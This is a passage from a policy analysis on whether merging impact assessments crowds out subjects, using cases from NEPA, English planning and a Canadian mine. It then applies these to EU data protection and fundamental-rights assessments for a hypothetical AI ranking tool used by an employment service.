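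English planning could provide a better test. Since 2017, EU-derived rules have required an EIA to cover "population and human health" rather than "human beings", and some developers also write a separate health impact assessment. Comparing the health chapters of EIAs with and without a separate assessment would show whether one weakens the other, but the available records make this difficult. Fischer and Muthoora reviewed the quality of health assessments in *Health Impact Assessment in Town Planning*, a study for Public Health England. According to the executive summary, *Research on Health Impact Assessments (HIA) in planning practice in England*, the EIA summaries they searched did not clearly state whether the developer had also written a health assessment. There is also no national collection of standalone health assessments. Researchers will have the same trouble with DPIAs and FRIAs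 unless each document records whether the other exists.

### When one process stands in for another

US courts have sometimes let an agency skip a NEPA impact statement because its own procedure already does the same job. This doctrine, called functional equivalence, dates from 1973. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had banned nearly all uses of the pesticide DDT after months of public hearings, and manufacturers argued that it should also have written an impact statement. A federal appeals court disagreed, because the EPA's purpose was to protect the environment and its hearings had already examined the environmental question in public. Courts have generally refused to extend the exemption to agencies with other main purposes, such as managing forests.

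Under this doctrine, subjects central to the agency's own statute are still analyzed in depth, but subjects the statute leaves out, such as effects on a town that depends on a factory, may not be. In 1998 the EPA adopted a policy of voluntarily writing NEPA documents where they would help, so it evidently saw some value in the broader format.

A disagreement between courts has produced something close to an experiment. The US Fish and Wildlife Service designates "critical habitat" for endangered species under a law with its own requirements for notice and economic analysis. One appeals court held in 1995 that the Service need not also write a NEPA document for a designation, partly because Congress had meant the species law's procedure to displace NEPA's. Another held in 1996 that it must, and its ruling binds the Service in New Mexico, Colorado and four other states. The Service then followed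 each ruling in its own territory. A researcher could grade the economic analyses that the species law requires in both sets of states. If they were thinner where the Service also owed a NEPA document, that would be evidence of crowding out in one agency under one statute. (The species differ between regions, so the analyses would need careful matching.)

Canada's 2012 law allowed a province's assessment to replace the federal one if it covered the federal list of factors and let the public take part. In 2013, British Columbia signed an agreement to use this option. The province wrote one report, and each government then made its own decision. Because the province already assessed economic, social, heritage and health effects, those subjects got more depth than the narrowed federal law would have required. The agreement still required the province to assess effects on fish and migratory birds.

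The arrangement removed the second group of assessors. Before it existed, both governments had assessed Prosperity, a proposed gold and copper mine in British Columbia that would have destroyed a lake. The provincial assessors found one significant harm, the loss of the lake and its fish, and ministers approved the mine in January 2010 because of its economic benefits. A federal panel also found significant harm to First Nations' use of the land and to grizzly bears, and the federal government rejected the mine that November. Landau expected overlap to have this benefit, with one group of assessors finding what another had not. But part of the disagreement was about values, and provincial assessors who had to write for both governments might have looked harder at subjects under federal responsibility.

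The EU has adopted a similar rule for AI in some regulated products, such as toys and medical devices. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission can limit specific AI Act duties where a product law already gives equivalent protection. It must name the products and duties concerned, and overall protection must not fall. American courts built their doctrine case by case, whereas the Commission will have to compare the AI Act with the product law in advance. Naming each duty helps because a merged procedure is more likely to drop a subject that nobody listed.

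### Overlap without duplication

The most discussed merger proposal for AI would combine the DPIA and the FRIA. Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, argues that the two overlap but do not duplicate each other. They overlap only when an AI system uses personal data and the deployer is also the controller. Otherwise an organisation may have to do one without the other. Even when they overlap, they come from laws that place duties on different parties and approach risk differently. In Mantelero's view, duplication happens when organisations carry out the two duties badly, and a well-designed joint form can prevent it.

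He also opposes abolishing the FRIA to save work. The employment service would still be liable for discriminating against jobseekers, but it would lose the early warning of the risk.

The legal argument is sound, although it rested partly on the words "shall complement", which the Omnibus has deleted. The conditions for overlap come from the scope of the two laws, and those conditions have not changed. The argument is weaker as an answer to complaints about burden, because an officer who describes the same tool twice has still spent the extra time, even if the law never required the repetition. Mantelero also has an interest in the remedy, because he has worked with the Catalan Data Protection Authority on its template.

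### The templates

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) on 10 March and published it on 14 April. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) explains that organisations may keep their own methods and need not use the template. But every data protection authority is to adopt it, either as its only form or as a "meta-template" with which national forms must agree. The consultation closed on 9 June, and Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* (2026) reported that the EDPB was reviewing the comments before adopting a final version, which had not appeared by early December. The template could also become compulsory, because under a pending proposal described in Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* (2026), the Commission would adopt a common DPIA template by law.

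The European Commission published its draft FRIA template on 16 November 2026, with an explanatory notice, and will take comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office wrote the template with help from FRA. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will help them fill it in.

The Catalan template, on the website of DPD en xarxa, the Catalan authority's network for data protection officers, already combines the DPIA and the FRIA. Its 64 pages begin with a general description of the project, the data and the AI system, which the office writes once. The DPIA takes up 40 pages and the FRIA five. These page counts exaggerate the difference in work, since the FRIA pages are mostly tables that an office repeats for each right. Still, someone with a week to finish the form will probably spend most of it on data protection. In October 2026 the Catalan authority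 also released free software that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*.

Mantelero's May 2026 note on fundamental rights in EU-funded research adds a FRIA method to the EU's traditional ethics review because that review does not specifically focus on fundamental rights. The method has one questionnaire for researchers and another for the experts who review them. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. The ban on averaging prevents what happened in the English appraisals, where a gain in one column hid a loss in another.

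| Template | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB draft | DPIA only | Final version awaited | No, though a pending proposal could change that |
| European Commission draft | FRIA, following the six elements of Article 27(1) | Open for comment until 15 January 2027 | Yes, once final |
| DPD en xarxa model | DPIA and FRIA, with a shared description | Published | No |
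| Mantelero's advice note | FRIA within research ethics review | Published in May 2026 | No; not official EU guidance |

Commenters on the EDPB draft want different things. The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) says banks want to refer to their existing records and risk assessments instead of filling in every field. Because banks must also carry out FRIAs for credit scoring, a supervisor reading a FRIA might follow a reference to a DPIA and find only another reference, to a security file. CEDPO (2026) is more concerned about organisations that treat the DPIA as a "documentation formality" and leave the data protection officer to write it alone. It wants clearer advice that people from several disciplines should contribute.

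### The employment service fills in both forms

Suppose the employment service completes its DPIA using the EDPB draft and then starts the FRIA. The table compares the six elements of Article 27(1), which the Commission's draft follows, with the fields the service has already completed.

| FRIA element | What the office can reuse | What it still has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Processes in which it uses the tool | Purposes, data flows and stages of processing | How a counsellor gets from the ranking to a training place |
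| Period and frequency of use | Launch date, end date, and scale and frequency of processing | Little, if the office re-ranks people on a fixed schedule |
| People and groups affected | Categories of jobseeker, including vulnerable groups | People without data in the tool, such as jobseekers' children |
| Specific risks of harm | Threats, and their likelihood and severity for jobseekers | Harm by group, using the vendor's information on the tool's limits |
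| Human oversight | Safeguards for people subject to automated decisions | Who oversees the tool, and how, under the vendor's instructions |
| Measures if harm occurs | The action plan, and procedures for correcting data | Who handles a complaint about a lost training place, and what they can do |

The office can reuse most of the description and some of the analysis. The DPIA form also has a field where the office records what it left out of the assessment and why. A FRIA team could use that record as its first list of things to investigate.

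The EDPB draft has fields with no counterpart in Article 27, such as the legal basis for using the data, retention periods and transfers abroad. It also requires evidence that the processing is effective and the least intrusive option, such as a description of the alternatives the office considered. This partly fills the gap that both laws leave on alternatives. The form ends with a decision to reject the processing, consult the authority, approve it or approve it with conditions. Article 27 requires no such decision. An office that signs off its DPIA before starting the FRIA will therefore have approved the tool before considering the jobseekers' children. It could avoid this by leaving the decision in the DPIA blank until both analyses are complete.

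Copying does the most damage in the risk section. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 jobseekers, 1,000 are over sixty. The tool wrongly predicts that 5% of the younger group and 20% of the older group will find work quickly, which pushes them down the queue for training. These errors affect 450 younger people and 200 older ones, or 6.5% overall. If the office's DPIA sets an acceptable error rate of 10%, the tool passes. Copying "errors within the accepted limit" into the FRIA would be accurate, but it would hide that the tool fails one older jobseeker in five.

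The EDPB draft also treats threats caused by the processing as designed separately from those caused by accidents and attacks. It sets a minimum list only for accidents and attacks, covering unauthorized access to the data, changes to it and its loss. A hurried officer could fill the risk table with security problems, paste it into the FRIA and miss the harm that the ranking tool can do without any breach, when it works as the vendor intended.

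The DPIA field on human oversight concerns the GDPR right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The office may write that the right is not affected because a counsellor makes the final decision. This legal conclusion may be wrong, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. If the office pastes the sentence into the FRIA, it becomes a claim that oversight works, but a counsellor with four minutes per jobseeker may simply accept the ranking. To describe oversight properly, the office would have to record how often counsellors depart from the ranking and what happens when they do.

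Complaints raise a similar problem. A jobseeker who finds a wrong birth date in the file can have it corrected under the GDPR, and the DPIA will describe how, but the course may be full by then. The FRIA should set out whether the office will hold a place, offer the next available one or do nothing.

Copies also go out of date. The amended text in *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* requires an office to update its FRIA if any of the six elements changes during use. If the office adds a data source and revises only the DPIA, a passage pasted into the FRIA becomes wrong. A cross-reference would stay current, but the FRIA's conclusions might go unreviewed even if the revised text no longer supported them. The same article lets a deployer rely, in similar cases, on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's assessment. The employment service could therefore use the vendor's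 assessment of a tool tested in another country, where older people may face a quite different job market.

### Four designs

Full integration, with one document and one analysis, saves the most hours. It might suit a municipal office whose part-time privacy officer would otherwise write two rushed assessments. In other settings, the evidence from mergers mostly counts against it. Economics gained most in the Commission's single assessment, and English appraisals absorbed the assessments that authorities tied to them most closely. In a joint DPIA and FRIA, data protection would probably dominate because officers know it best. The penalties also favor data protection, since the GDPR sets fines for failing to carry out a DPIA, while the AI Act's own schedule of fines does not mention Article 27. Rating each right separately, as in the May 2026 note, would limit this dominance.

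Assessments can share a system description but keep their analyses separate, which preserves most of the savings. The Catalan template is close to this design, as was the Alaskan impact statement. *Getting on with Integrated Impact Assessment* (Baines and Morgan, 2006) made a related proposal for one set of guiding principles and many methods.

The weakness of a shared description is that an error in it affects both analyses. Suppose an officer leaves out an important fact, such as a data source the vendor added late, in one description out of ten. Two officers working independently would both miss it once in a hundred times, but a shared description would miss it once in ten. If a counsellor and someone from the vendor each read the description and each notice half of such omissions, one description in forty would still have the gap. That check might take two of the ten hours saved. Using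 different evidence for the two analyses also helps. The European Commission's *Recital 96* encourages public deployers to involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society in a FRIA, though it says only that they "could" do so. The office's DPIA might already record some jobseekers' views about their data. Asking them what would happen if they lost a training place would produce new information.

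A single coordinating body changes who reads the assessments, but offices still write them much as before. In several EU countries the data protection authority is also a market surveillance authority, so one regulator could compare an office's two assessments and notice contradictions. The Omnibus goes further for AI in the largest platforms and search engines. The Commission supervises these under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and the platform's existing risk assessment is the "first point of entry" for assessing the AI. But officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

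Coordination is most useful when one regime's safeguard blocks another's check, as happened in South Wales, where better paperwork would not have solved the problem. The Omnibus now lets deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, if other data would not do and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. The employment service could then test its ranking by ethnic group, but would have to record why it needed the data. But a single regulator that gets used to accepting tidy forms will accept them under both laws, and one that is short of staff will neglect both.

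Fully separate regimes give the most independence if different people do the work and look at different evidence. The two reviews of the Prosperity mine cost more than one would have, but they protected an irreplaceable lake. Separate regimes therefore make the most sense when a mistake is irreversible and each team has its own funding. Most employment services have no second team and make no decision as final as draining a lake. If one officer writes both assessments from the same vendor's brochure, separate forms take more hours and add little protection.

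For the employment service, a shared description with separate analyses and a single final decision seems best, with someone other than the privacy officer leading the FRIA. The law now permits this but doesn't require it. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a brief by the Spanish consumer group CECU, describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond the template. The design of the final template will therefore matter a good deal.

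The AI Office can test the choice before it settles the form. It asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. It could ask half the volunteers to write the risk section before consulting their DPIA, and let the other half start by copying from the DPIA. Independent reviewers could then count the harms in each group's FRIAs that the DPIAs had missed.
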